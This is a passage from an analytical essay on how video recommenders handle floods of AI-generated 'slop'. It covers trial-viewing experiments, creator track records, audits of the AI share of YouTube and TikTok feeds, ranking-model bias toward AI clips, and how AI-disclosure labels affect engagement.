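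While upload volumes are manageable, a platform can test new videos with little loss of viewing time. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Fresh Content Needs More Attention*, reserved one place in the feed for new and little-watched uploads on a Google platform with billions of users. A video left the reserved place once it had enough positive responses to compete on its own. Over a month, total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' videos rose by 5.5%.

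The longer-run gains were larger. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, reserved places raised the number of videos that became popular within three months by about 50%, and this held for both modest and huge successes. In a separate four-week test, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The more they hid, the fewer users came away satisfied each day. Platforms therefore have a commercial reason to keep looking for new talent. The 50% gain also means that the recommender was missing many good videos before the present flood, so Zou and Xu's assumption that the top pool starts out almost entirely good overstates how well the old system worked.

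Both companies found that creators post more when their videos get more exposure. Uploads rose in Google's one-month test and were still rising at the end. On Kwai, the number of people posting each day was 2.9% higher after 21 days. The increase was welcome when the extra uploads came from people, but a guaranteed audience also encourages slop operators. However, 200 trial views would earn only 10 cents at the generous rate of 50 cents per thousand, which is less than even the cheapest slideshow costs to make.

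### What a platform knows before anyone watches

Platforms have several sources of information about quality besides viewers' attention, which Zou and Xu conclude is the only one. Each of these other sources weakens their argument by a different amount.

A creator's track record is the most useful. Pinterest's system scores a new item with a formula that, in slightly different letters, is:

estimated response rate = (p × w + e) ÷ (w + n)

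Here p is the response rate that the system predicts before showing the item to anyone, based on the item's content and what is known about its provider. The weight w is the number of showings that the prediction is worth, n is the number of actual showings, and e is the number of positive responses. Suppose w is 100 and an item gets one response in 20 showings. If p is 5%, the estimate is 5%. If p is 1%, the estimate is 1.7%.

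A channel's record also combines viewer responses across its videos. A channel that posts a thousand videos, each shown to one trial viewer, has had a thousand viewers, enough to tell whether people like what it makes. Operators can avoid this by opening new accounts, but each account starts with no record.

Followers help in much the same way. *SocRipple* (Jaspal, Dalwani and Ramineni, 2025) describes a system from Meta that shows a new video first to the creator's followers, then to users whose tastes resemble those of the followers who responded. In a two-week test, the share of showings that went to videos less than a day old rose by 36%, and people responded to them as often as before. Followers are a better-chosen trial audience than strangers, so the system learns more from each view.

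A platform can also score a video from its pictures, sound and text. Saket and colleagues tested a model that did this for new posts on ShareChat and compared it with using the average for the post's genre. They measured how often each method ranked a successful view above an unsuccessful one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The genre average did so 60.5% of the time and the model 63.1%. If the scores for good and mediocre videos followed bell curves of equal width, a filter this weak would pass about 59% of good videos and 41% of mediocre ones, far from 90% and 10%.

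A video's content is more useful for finding the right audience. *VCG* (2026) matched unseen videos to shoppers from their content alone, and over four weeks the number of videos watched at least halfway rose by 50% (margin of error 22% to 78%). Better matching makes each trial view more informative, because a viewer's boredom may only mean that the platform showed the video to the wrong person.

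Wang and colleagues used this idea at Google in 2025. Their system doesn't show a new video to viewers whose predicted satisfaction is well below the video's average so far. Trial showings fell by 20%, while the number of videos the main recommender could use grew by 10%. That is roughly 1.4 times as many usable videos per trial showing, a large improvement for one change. It would make up for a 40% rise in uploads, but a tenfold rise would need several more improvements of that size.

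Zou and Xu consider having a machine review videos first. They object that each review costs money, and that a machine can tell whether a video passes a minimum standard but not whether it expresses something well. Machine review would block garbage but let through the many competent, forgettable videos. They therefore turn to expert curators, who can judge a video without using up the audience's time.

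Near-duplicates are the biggest omission, because a platform doesn't have to test every copy. If 10,000 original videos arrive with 990,000 others made from 1,000 templates, testing each file on 100 people takes 100 million views. Testing each original and each template on 100 people takes 1.1 million. In Zou and Xu's formula, N should count the items that need separate tests, and slop made in bulk may add far fewer of these than it adds files.

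Operators can evade grouping by varying their templates, which AI tools make easy. Grouping can also cause a good original to be judged by its imitations. History channels are vulnerable to this because narrated history is an easy format to copy.

### What extra filters add

Each of these sources can act as another filter, and their effects multiply. The odds that a video is good are the ratio of good videos to mediocre ones, so if 0.05% of videos are good, the odds are about 1 to 2,000. A filter that passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones raises those odds ninefold. The table starts at 1 to 2,000 and adds filters whose errors are independent.

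| Filters, all 90/10 | Good share of the videos that pass | Good videos that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Trial viewing only | 0.45% | 90% |
| One more | 3.9% | 81% |
| Two more | 27% | 73% |
| Three more | 77% | 66% |

When only 0.05% of uploads are good, adding two filters to trial viewing raises the share of good videos among those selected to nearly the 32% that trial viewing achieved alone when 5% of uploads were good. Zou and Xu are right that accurate trials can't restore selection after a hundredfold dilution, but a platform with two more good, independent tests could. Each filter also rejects a tenth of the remaining good videos, so trial viewing and three extra filters together lose about a third of them, as the last column shows.

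Real filters are much less independent than this. Most learn from the same viewing records, so a content score trained on which videos people finished will favour the same punchy openings that do well in trials. A mediocre video that passes the trial is therefore likely to pass the content score too.

If an extra filter still passes 90% of good videos but also passes half of the mediocre ones that got through the trial, it multiplies the odds that a video is good by 1.8 instead of nine. Two such filters raise the share of good videos from 0.45% to 1.4%, instead of to 27%.

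Operators also adapt to filters. A test may be independent of the others when the platform introduces it but lose that independence once operators learn to pass it. Zou and Xu describe how a metric becomes less informative about quality as makers tune their videos to it. Track records and followers hold up better because a channel has to earn them from viewers over months, whereas a good thumbnail is much easier to copy.

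### Why newcomers lose first

The filters that hold up best rely on a creator's record and followers, which newcomers don't have. The recommender has to judge a newcomer's first video by trial viewing and content scores, the two methods that volume and tuning weaken most. An established creator's video starts with an audience that will probably watch it, however many other videos arrive that day.

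The flood also lowers the platform's predictions for new accounts. In Pinterest's formula, a new account's starting prediction depends partly on how similar accounts have performed. Suppose that new accounts used to get p = 5%, that slop has dragged the figure down to 1%, and that the platform shows only items with an estimate of at least 4%. A talented newcomer whose videos win over 8% of viewers would now start below the threshold. It would take about 75 showings at that 8% rate to raise the estimate to 4%, but a recommender that followed the rule strictly would never show the videos.

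Recommenders soften the rule by adding a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for an unseen video and shrinks with each showing. According to *Guiding the Recommender* (2026), if the bonus runs out before enough positive responses come in, the video's score drops below the cut-off and the system stops recommending it for good. The paper suggests that creators buy promotion to get through this period faster. Newcomers who can't afford promotion are at a disadvantage.

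Some new creators may stop trying if early tests become noisier. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a new creator's expected exposure as a small default amount plus a large prize multiplied by the chance of passing the early test. If the default is 100 views and the prize is 100,000, a creator with a 10% chance of passing expects 10,100 views. If noisier tests cut that chance to 1%, the creator expects 1,100. When careful work barely raises the odds, creators have less reason to put effort into a video, and in the model many promising newcomers put in less. This result is theoretical and isn't based on measurements of real creators, but it describes a loss of effort that upload counts wouldn't show.

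Zou and Xu expect platforms to make the problem worse on purpose. They argue that a platform can tolerate a talented unknown going unnoticed, but not the loss of a creator who already attracts advertisers. So when content floods in, it protects proven accounts first and makes it harder for newcomers to get in. They give the example of a science fiction magazine that blocked more than 500 machine-generated stories in the first twenty days of February 2023. Its editors couldn't keep up and closed submissions, which shut out human writers as well.

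Platforms may not all behave this way. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) works out how a platform would allocate traffic if it cared only about revenue. It would promote only some creators, and at times it would send all its traffic to one. But that creator can be someone with high growth potential whom a simpler rule would have overlooked.

Pinterest's engineers found a rich-get-richer effect that favoured established providers, partly because the ranking model relied on past engagement and so underrated new content. They withheld some of that history from the model during training, gave unseen items extra weight and set aside a separate pool for exploring them. Showings of new content rose by 350%, and the number of successful content providers roughly doubled in a year.

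This happened on a site of images and product listings, and the count of successful providers doesn't separate people from bulk uploaders. Still, the result shows that the bias against newcomers is partly an engineering choice. A platform under pressure from slop has a reason to restore that bias, because every place it opens for an unknown creator is also open to an operator with fifty new accounts.

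## Measuring how much of the feed is AI-made

The strain that upload volume puts on a recommender depends on the AI share of uploads, which neither YouTube nor TikTok publishes. Outsiders can't draw a random sample of uploads, so they count the AI-made videos among those a platform shows them. The two most quoted counts come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. Its *AI Slop Report* put the AI-made share at 21% on YouTube Shorts, and *The TikTok AI Slop Report* put it at 59% on TikTok.

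Both percentages describe what one new account saw. Any such count requires choosing whose feed to watch, which videos in it to include, what makes a video AI-made, and whether to count videos, views or money. Changing one of these choices can double or halve the result.

### The YouTube count

In October 2025, Kapwing ran a fresh-account test, in which it opened a new YouTube account and went through the first 500 Shorts in its feed. It classified 104 videos (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is often made with AI. The first 16 videos were neither.

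It is a mistake to quote the 33% as the AI share or add it to the 21%, as people sometimes do. The report never states how many of the 104 AI-made videos were also among the 165 brainrot videos. The share of the feed that was AI-made, brainrot or both was 33% if all of them were, and 54% if none were. Two clues favour the lower figure. The report opens by putting "AI slop or brainrot" at 21–33% of the feed, a range that would be too low if the two groups were separate, and Kapwing later described the same 104 videos as "AI brainrot". On that reading, about 61 of the 500 videos were brainrot made without AI, and the AI share is 21%.

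The original report calls the 104 videos "AI-generated" in one place and treats them as slop in another. It doesn't explain how the tester recognised AI, or whether a carefully made AI-assisted video would have counted.

In the other half of the study, staff searched the 100 top trending channels in every country for ones that post AI slop. Down (2025) reports in *Going down the tubes* that 278 of the 15,000 channels (1.9%) posted only AI slop, and that these had 63 billion views and 221 million subscribers. The countries rank differently depending on the measure. Pakistan had 20 slop channels in its top 100. Spain had only eight, but they had the most subscribers of any country's (20.2 million), while South Korea's 11 had the most views (8.45 billion).

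Kapwing also cites a Guardian analysis in which nearly one in ten of the world's fastest-growing channels in July 2025 posted only AI content. That is about five times the 1.9%, partly because new channels are more likely to be among the fastest-growing, and most AI channels are new.

### Views and money

YouTube Shorts passed 200 billion views a day in June 2025, according to the marketing site Elite Content Marketer. At that rate, the 278 channels' 63 billion lifetime views equal less than eight hours of Shorts viewing. Even if all those views had come within one year, they would be about 0.09% of that year's Shorts views. The true AI share must be higher, because the 278 exclude every smaller AI channel and every channel that mixes AI videos with others.

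The slop channels' estimated revenue is also a small fraction of what YouTube pays out. Down gives it as $117 million a year. YouTube says it paid creators, musicians and media firms over $100 billion in the four years to 2025, or about $25 billion a year, so the channels' share is about 0.5%. Their share of what independent creators receive would be larger, because part of the $25 billion goes to record labels and broadcasters.

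The $117 million is a rough estimate. Kapwing took it from Social Blade, a site that estimates a channel's income by multiplying its annual views by an average rate, and used the midpoint of each estimate. In Kapwing's report, Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey, had 2.07 billion views and an estimated $4.25 million a year, which implies a rate of about $2.05 per thousand views. The break-even points given earlier assumed a generous Shorts rate of 50 cents per thousand. At that rate, 63 billion views would earn $31.5 million, or 0.13% of YouTube's annual payouts. At the low rate of 2.5 cents, they would earn about $1.6 million. The total would be lower if some of the channels were not in the payment programme.

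The estimate is therefore probably too high for these channels if most of their views are on Shorts, and too low for AI video as a whole because it leaves out thousands of smaller operators. Nobody outside YouTube can work out how far these errors offset each other. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* reports that the ten highest earners in the group account for $33.6 million, more than a quarter of the total.

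### The TikTok count

Kapwing repeated the fresh-account test on TikTok in May 2026 and classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop. A subheading in the report reads "One in Three", which contradicts the count and is evidently an error.

For a second measurement, staff picked 20 popular categories, chose at least three popular hashtags in each, and coded the 10,742 videos featured on those hashtags' pages.

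| Category | AI slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and Education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

The pattern fits the production costs, which have fallen least for videos in which a person has to appear and do something. (Whether human creators in the high-AI categories have lost views needs a different test.)

The Kids figure is the share of slop among 2,000 videos on the pages of selected hashtags, though Kapwing presents it as the share among all TikTok videos aimed at children. On #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop, compared with about one in ten on #babytok, so the average depends on which hashtags were sampled. Hashtag pages may also favour operators who fill their captions with keywords. One badly animated counting lesson in the report has dozens of keywords in its description.

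The coding rule is also broader than the definition at the top of the report, which requires slop to be careless and low-quality. In practice staff counted any video with obvious AI visuals, plus low-quality compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices. Chloe VS History, a channel with a realistic AI presenter, shows how awkward this is. A coder who takes Chloe for a real woman would leave the videos out, while one who spots the AI would call them slop, however much care their maker, Jonathan Laramy, took. (Viewers have in fact complained about the history.)

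### Why "three times YouTube" is unreliable

*Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026), like other reports, gives TikTok's rate as three times that of YouTube Shorts. That is about right, since the rates were 59% and 21%, a ratio of 2.8. But the two tests were seven months apart, and the TikTok test counted compilations with AI voices, which the YouTube report doesn't mention.

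If a sixth of the TikTok slop consisted of such compilations, and YouTube's share had grown by half by May 2026, TikTok's share would be 49% and YouTube's 31%, a ratio of 1.6. YouTube's share could also have fallen, since Kapwing later found that YouTube had shut down 16 large slop channels. Settling the ratio would require testing both platforms on the same day under the same rule.

Search Engine Journal notes that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the gap between human-made and AI-made video. A startling percentage also brings the company publicity. But Kapwing sells AI-powered tools, so it has little to gain from turning people against AI video altogether. A better reason for caution is that outsiders can't recode the 500 videos.

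### Audits of search results

AI Forensics, a European research group, studied search results instead of the feed because the feed depends so heavily on each user's behaviour. In June 2025 its researchers searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags on politics, history, health and the Pope, using accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland, and coded the top 30 results for each. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. The text gives 4.9% for Instagram, but the counts by country add up to 19 of 690, or under 3%.

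The coding was more careful than Kapwing's. Two people judged each video separately, without seeing its caption, hashtags or AI label, and discussed every disagreement. They disagreed on about 10% of a practice sample and about 4% afterwards. They put 3.65% of the TikTok videos in a separate category for doubtful cases.

The measured share of AI videos depends on whether partly AI-made videos count. In the first TikTok collection by Stanusch and colleagues, 183 of 720 results (25%) contained AI imagery. Sixty of those mixed it with ordinary footage, and excluding them lowers the share to 17%. Counting only labeled videos would have given a still lower figure, because 58% of the AI videos in that collection had no label. In the second collection, 41% had none. Creators had applied all but one of the labels found.

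The researchers picked several hashtag topics because AI images of them had already caused controversy, which probably raised the total. The wording of the hashtags also mattered. In Poland, more than half of the results for the Pope hashtag in the second collection were AI-made. In Spain, the equivalent hashtag, #papa, returned no AI-made results, partly because the word also means "dad" and brought up videos about fathers.

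Results for the same searches also changed a good deal in ten days. The AI share of political results rose from 9% to 28% in Poland and fell from 24% to 10% in Germany. A single day's count on a small sample isn't enough to tell a trend from short-term fluctuation.

AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) followed 354 TikTok accounts that post almost only AI content and found 43,000 posts with 4.5 billion views, about 105,000 per post. AI videos can therefore draw large audiences on TikTok, but the study doesn't measure AI's share of the feed, because the researchers sought out these accounts and there is no comparable total for the rest of TikTok.

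The same problem affects counts of AI videos when they are generated. *Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that text-to-video services will generate 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos in 2026. The estimate combines output disclosed by six companies with the paper's own measurements of two more services, Sora and HeyGen. People discard many clips or keep them private, and a single upload may contain a dozen. The estimate also leaves out slideshows and code-drawn videos, so the number of AI uploads could be higher or lower.

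### Children's feeds

The New York Times audited what YouTube recommends to young children, and The Star reprinted the investigation in full as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). Over several weeks, reporters watched videos from popular children's channels such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms Rachel, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos by eye and also checked them with an AI detector.

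The widely repeated figure of "more than 40%" comes from one session that followed one CoComelon video. If that session contained 30 Shorts, 12 of them AI-made, sampling error alone would allow a range of 25% to 58%. The article gives no percentage for the other sessions. It is stronger evidence that a toddler who starts with a well-known channel can reach a run of AI videos within minutes than it is for the 40% figure.

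The investigation also showed that labels can miss much of this material, because much of it is animated and YouTube doesn't require labels on animated AI videos. Some of the clips were also smooth enough to pass casual inspection, so both labels and human coders will tend to undercount AI videos.

### How much one account can tell

Treat the 500 videos as independent draws, like marbles from a jar, and the usual formula for the margin of error is:

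margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The observed share on YouTube was 20.8% of 500 videos, with a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points, so the range is 17–24%. The TikTok range is 54–63%.

A recommender responds to each video the viewer watches, so similar videos arrive in runs and 500 videos hold less information than 500 independent ones. If they come in runs of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between videos in the same run, they hold only about as much information as 135 independent videos.

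Feeds also differ between accounts, depending on location, language, the day, and chance reactions to the first few videos. Sampling more videos from one account cannot show how large these differences are, so the last row of the table assumes that the AI-made share varies between new accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| Assumption | YouTube | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Every video is an independent draw | 17–24% | 54–63% |
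| Similar videos arrive in runs | 14–28% | 51–67% |
| Videos arrive in runs and accounts differ | 0–42% | 38–80% |

Even in the last row, the 38-point gap between the platforms is about two and a half times its standard error. The feed in the TikTok test therefore probably did contain more slop than the one in the YouTube test, whatever the exact ratio.

The tester's behaviour adds a bias that these ranges leave out. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, an audit of mental health videos on TikTok, treats watch time as the main driver of recommendations, so a tester who pauses to judge whether videos are AI-made may be shown more of them. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, programmed their accounts to skip videos after 0.2 to 2 seconds, which is too fast for a human to judge a convincing clip. The Decoder reports that on YouTube the proportion of AI videos rose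 steadily after the first 16 videos. The recommender may have been learning from the tester, or it may start new users on safe, popular videos and then widen the range.

The most common error is to treat a new account's feed as typical of everyone's. TikTok shows new users broadly popular videos until it has data on what they like, and most viewing comes from established users. If new accounts make up 2% of viewing and 59% of what they see is slop, while established accounts see 10%, the platform's overall share is about 11%. The share could also be above 59% if established users develop a taste for slop and are shown more of it than new users are.

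### A better audit

Under the same assumptions about how accounts differ, and ignoring the runs, spreading the viewing over more accounts helps far more than watching longer on each one.

| Accounts × videos each | Videos to code | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 500 | 500 | ±20 points |
| 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 | ±20 points |
| 25 × 20 | 500 | ±5 points |
| 25 × 100 | 2,500 | ±4 points |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | ±2 points |

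Kapwing could have cut its margin of error to a quarter of its size by coding the same number of videos from 25 accounts. Researchers who audit TikTok for other purposes already use multiple accounts. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a study of advertising, used pairs of accounts with the same name, age and behaviour, so that differences between the two would show the recommender's randomness. Kaplan and colleagues ran several accounts at the same time, repeated the experiment five times for each topic, and cloned accounts by replaying their viewing history to TikTok. Because clones start with the same history, a researcher could have one watch AI videos to the end and another skip them, then compare their feeds to measure how much AI video a viewer can avoid.

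The audit should include accounts with some history. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), another TikTok audit, warns that new accounts may not reflect how the system treats established users and recommends using older ones. Building a history means choosing each account's interests, and an account with only one interest is still a poor copy of a real user. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) used 30 accounts that watched 40 videos a day under three fixed rules: lingering on the study's topic, avoiding it, or giving every video 6 to 8 seconds. An AI-video audit could use the same rules. Viewing records from volunteers would be better still, though volunteers may not be typical users.

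*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) covered several countries by routing accounts through VPNs, which disguise a device's location. TikTok may have served some of the study's 36,971 videos differently as a result. Using phones with local connections avoids this problem.

Studies also need a rule on whether to count adverts. In *From Scroll to Sale*, 30% of the 80,169 videos were adverts. If the same share of Kapwing's 500 Shorts had been adverts, and none of those were AI-made, excluding them would have raised the AI share from 21% to 30%.

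Researchers should record everything the accounts are shown on a fixed viewing schedule before anyone classifies it, so that coders' interest in particular videos doesn't affect the recommendations. Recording also preserves videos that later disappear, as the first clip in Kapwing's TikTok test apparently did. Two coders should then independently classify each video as fully AI-made, partly AI-made, not AI-made or unclear, without seeing its label or caption. They should judge separately whether it is slop. At 30 seconds a video, 2,500 videos would take the two coders about 42 hours combined.

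Agreement between coders doesn't prove that they are right, because a convincing fake can fool both. Measuring their error rate requires mixing in a set of clips of known origin. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people recognise AI video, shows how to build such a set. The study used three tools to generate clips and paired each with a human-made clip of similar subject, look and length. An auditor would need to include clips with sound and clips from recent models, since coders who learned from the flaws in last year's AI videos will miss newer ones.

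With the error rates known, the observed share can be corrected:

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If coders flag 21% of a feed as AI-made, wrongly flagging 3% of human videos and catching 80% of AI ones, the true share is about 23%. If they catch only half of the AI videos, it is about 38%. As AI video improves, correcting for these coding errors may come to matter more than sampling error.

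The last step is to weight the results. A feed count treats every video equally, whether the viewer watched for a minute or swiped away at once. YouTube's public view count has the same flaw for Shorts, because since March 2025 it has included every play, with no minimum watch time. The audit should therefore also report the AI share of watch time. Only volunteers' records can supply this, because whoever programs an automated account decides how long it watches. The audit should then weight each group's result by that group's share of the platform's viewing.

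### What platforms could publish

A platform could do all this more cheaply and accurately by drawing 10,000 views at random from a month's records and having trained staff classify each video as AI-made or not. Popular videos would come up more often, so the result would estimate the AI share of views without weighting. If the share were 20%, the margin of error would be under one percentage point. The same method works for minutes watched, dollars paid out and uploads, and the uploads figure is the one needed to judge the strain on trial viewing.

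The figures platforms release now are much less useful. Kapwing notes that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but this can't be turned into a percentage without the total number of videos, and the label misses much of the AI material. *YouTube shares data on how creators are using AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a survey commissioned by YouTube in which nearly two-thirds of people who post videos wanted to use AI to insert themselves into their content. The survey measures interest in a tool, not how much of the feed is AI-made.

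A YouTube spokesperson told The Decoder that the company aims to connect users with high-quality content "regardless of how it was made", which gives it little reason to measure how much of that content is AI-made. It might also fear that a precise definition would help operators make videos that fall just outside it. But a platform can publish the AI-made share of its feed, the instructions given to the people who label videos, and their error rates while keeping its automatic detectors secret. Separate figures for new accounts, children's viewing and each main category would matter more than the overall average, because the average can be low even when children's feeds are mostly AI-made.

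## Checking whether AI videos win view for view, and what labels change

An audit that measured AI's share of both uploads and views would also show how the average AI video does against the average human one. If odds are again a share divided by the remainder, then:

views per AI video ÷ views per human video = odds of views ÷ odds of uploads

On the invented platform in the first section, AI videos make up 50% of uploads and 10% of views, so the average AI video gets a ninth of the views of the average human one, a ratio of 0.11. This gap may only reflect which channels have had time to build a following, rather than what viewers prefer. The table splits the same platform's videos by the age of the channel.

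| | AI videos | Views per AI video | Human videos | Views per human video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New channels | 480 | 600 | 250 | 400 |
| Established channels | 20 | 35,600 | 250 | 35,600 |
| All | 500 | 2,000 | 500 | 18,000 |

AI videos do better than human ones on new channels here and equally well on established ones. They do much worse overall because 480 of the 500 AI videos come from new channels.

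A fair comparison would match videos by channel age, genre and length. It would also measure responses per showing instead of total views, because the recommender decides how often each video is shown. Only the platforms have records of those showings. Outsiders have studied parts of the question: whether ranking software favours AI video, whether viewers recognise it, and what changes when it is labelled.

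### Whether ranking software favours AI video

Ranking software that scored AI videos too high would give them extra views even if viewers had no preference between AI and human-made videos. In *Generative Ghost*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in search, where software sorts videos by how well they match a description the user types.

Gao and colleagues started with 1,000 real clips from a research collection in which every clip has 20 written captions. The language model GPT-4 merged each clip's captions into one description, and two video generators, CogVideoX and OpenSora, each made a new clip from it. OpenSora also made two closer copies of each real clip, one using a single frame and the other using the first half. This produced four sets of 1,000 AI clips, with each AI clip paired with a real one. The researchers mixed each set with the real clips, searched the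 mixture with each of three openly available models (Frozen in Time, ALPRO and InternVideo), and recorded how high each clip in a pair ranked.

When Frozen in Time searched a mixture of real and CogVideoX clips, the right AI clip came first in 23.8% of searches and its real counterpart in 6.9%. Part of the gap exists because the AI clips were easier to find. When the model searched each set separately, it put the right clip first 29.8% of the time for AI clips and 22.9% for real ones. The researchers therefore subtract the gap that those separate results would predict. On their scale, a raw score of −200 means that only AI clips come first and +200 that only real ones do. The raw gap is −110 and the corrected gap is −84.

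The results are more mixed than the clear preference for AI video described in the paper's summary. The corrected first-place score favours AI clips in nine of twelve tests, which cover three models and four sets. The three exceptions all come from InternVideo, the most accurate model, searching OpenSora clips. In one of them, the real twin came first in 29.1% of searches and the AI twin in 16.2%. Further down the list, InternVideo still ranked the AI clips higher, and a measure that combines first place with median and average rank favours AI in ten of the twelve tests.

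AI clips may also do well for a reason that has little to do with bias. The generators worked from the same captions that describe the real clips, so an AI clip shows little beyond what the captions mention, while a real clip shows many things they leave out. The correction removes this advantage only to the extent that it appears when the software searches each set separately.

The training result is more worrying because it suggests that search software trained on whatever people upload could come to favour AI videos without the company noticing. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on 9,000 real clips, and its corrected first-place score moved 49 points towards real video. When they swapped 1,800 of those clips for AI twins, the score was 90 points lower, about 40 points further towards AI than before any extra training. On the combined measure, the two changes roughly cancelled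 out. The lean towards AI grew as they raised the AI share of the training clips from 20% to 80%.

To correct this, they trained InternVideo on pairs of twins and penalised it whenever it scored the AI clip above the real one. In mixed searches afterwards, the AI twin never came first. The real one came first 41.2% of the time, exactly as often as when the library held no AI clips. The correction also worked on clips from CogVideoX, although the training pairs came only from OpenSora. But a model that never ranks the AI twin first favours real footage. A platform that wanted even treatment would need a gentler penalty, while one that wanted to favour real footage could use this method as long as new generators leave similar traces.

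None of this necessarily carries over to a feed, where viewers don't type descriptions. A clip that matches a caption perfectly gains nothing there if people swipe it away. Under the formula from Pinterest's system, viewing data soon outweigh the system's initial prediction. For example, the system might predict that 7% of viewers will respond to an AI video when only 5% do. If that prediction counts as much as 100 showings, the estimate falls to 6% after 100 showings and 5.02% after 10,000.

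The bias could still matter during trial viewing, when a platform that scores unseen videos from their pictures and sound has little other information about them. It also applies directly to people who search YouTube or TikTok instead of scrolling. The clips in the test were four to nine seconds long and came from generators that are now well out of date, so the size of the bias today is uncertain, even for search.

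### What viewers do when nobody tells them

Viewers can avoid AI videos only if they recognise them. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, published in November 2026, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half of the clips were AI-generated and half were filmed by people. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The study's average scores for how well participants told the two kinds of clip apart, and which answer they leaned towards, imply that they judged about 62% of the AI clips and 36% of the human ones to be AI-made. If 20 of every 100 videos in a feed were AI-made and viewers made errors at those rates, they would suspect 12 AI videos and 29 human ones, so about seven in ten of the videos they suspected would be human-made. Viewers who aren't taking a test probably suspect fewer videos, so they would wrongly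 suspect fewer human creators but miss more AI videos.

Participants expected to get 62% right on average, which is what they got. But when asked to rank themselves among 100 adults, they placed themselves 63rd from the bottom on average, 12.8 points too high for the group as a whole.

People who were surer of their individual judgements than their accuracy justified, a different kind of overconfidence, said they were more willing to send the clips to family or friends. They also leaned towards calling clips human-made. This score is certainty minus accuracy, so being wrong more often also raises it, and the study can't show that certainty causes sharing. Willingness to share was low overall, averaging 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 7. People who used AI tools more and rated their own AI literacy higher were more overconfident on every measure.

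It is less clear how people act once they know AI made a video. *PaperTok* (2026) describes a test of software that turns research papers into short videos. When asked whether knowing that AI had made the videos affected their opinion, 36 of 100 ordinary viewers said they trusted the videos less and 55 said it made no difference. Of the 18 researchers who took part, 12 said they trusted the videos less. These answers are self-reported, and someone who trusts a video less may still watch it to the end.

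The largest comparison of how audiences behave toward AI and human work covers text, not video. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) collected nearly a million LinkedIn posts and used software to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how heavily AI wrote or edited each one. They compared each person's posts with that person's other posts, so that differences in fame between people wouldn't skew the result. A post that scored 0.1 higher got 1.5% more reactions and comments on average.

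Ten features of the posts' form, including length, number of links, and requests to comment or share, accounted for 92% of that advantage. AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links, and both go with more engagement on LinkedIn. With the ten features held constant, the AI score made almost no difference.

Whether to hold length constant depends on the question. Readers don't seem to like AI prose for its own sake, so the figure near zero is the right one for questions about taste. The total is a better measure of displacement, because a rival author who doesn't use AI has lost ground whether or not length explains the difference. Authors whose AI use rose noticeably got 5.6% more engagement per post in the later half of their record than in the earlier half and posted 10.7% more often, which comes to roughly 17% more engagement in all. Authors whose AI use fell got 6.4% less per post.

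There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to video. An author who starts trying harder may both turn to AI and write better posts, so AI need not be the cause of the higher engagement. The detection software also makes mistakes, and put 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT existed in its most AI-like class. LinkedIn posts are tied to the author's name and career, unlike videos on a faceless channel. The result also reversed when Wu and colleagues compared posts across different authors, controlling for length, links, topic and follower counts, and posts with higher AI scores got less engagement. A study that compares AI video channels with human ones, instead of following the same creators as they take up AI, could therefore overstate or understate AI's effect.

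### What a label does to engagement

The LinkedIn authors mostly didn't disclose their use of AI. TikTok began requiring creators to disclose it for realistic content, and *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) compared how audiences responded to posts before and after the rule. The data cover 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' summary for marketers, *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts that disclosed AI got 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

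Labeled and unlabeled posts also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran eight experiments, and the results agreed with the data from real posts. In the published version, Carney and the same co-authors rule out worries about quality and a general dislike of AI as the cause. They trace the drop to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond a viewer feels with a creator. People who saw a disclosure thought the creator had put in 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to the creator. The effect disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require skill.

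If that explanation is right, labels hurt human creators the most, because a presenter's loyal viewers feel a bond that viewers of a talking-cat channel hardly feel. Science Says warns that the effect may not apply to accounts whose audience expects AI. A 7% loss also wouldn't deter a slop operator, since the $1 explainer that earns $2.50 on average would still earn $2.33.

Experiments at Copenhagen Business School also found that labels reduce engagement. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two experiments, in which 325 and 371 people looked at Instagram profiles. Sørensen, writing for the school, says that engagement fell for posts labelled as AI-enhanced as well as AI-generated, and fell most for emotional posts, which fits the idea of a damaged bond.

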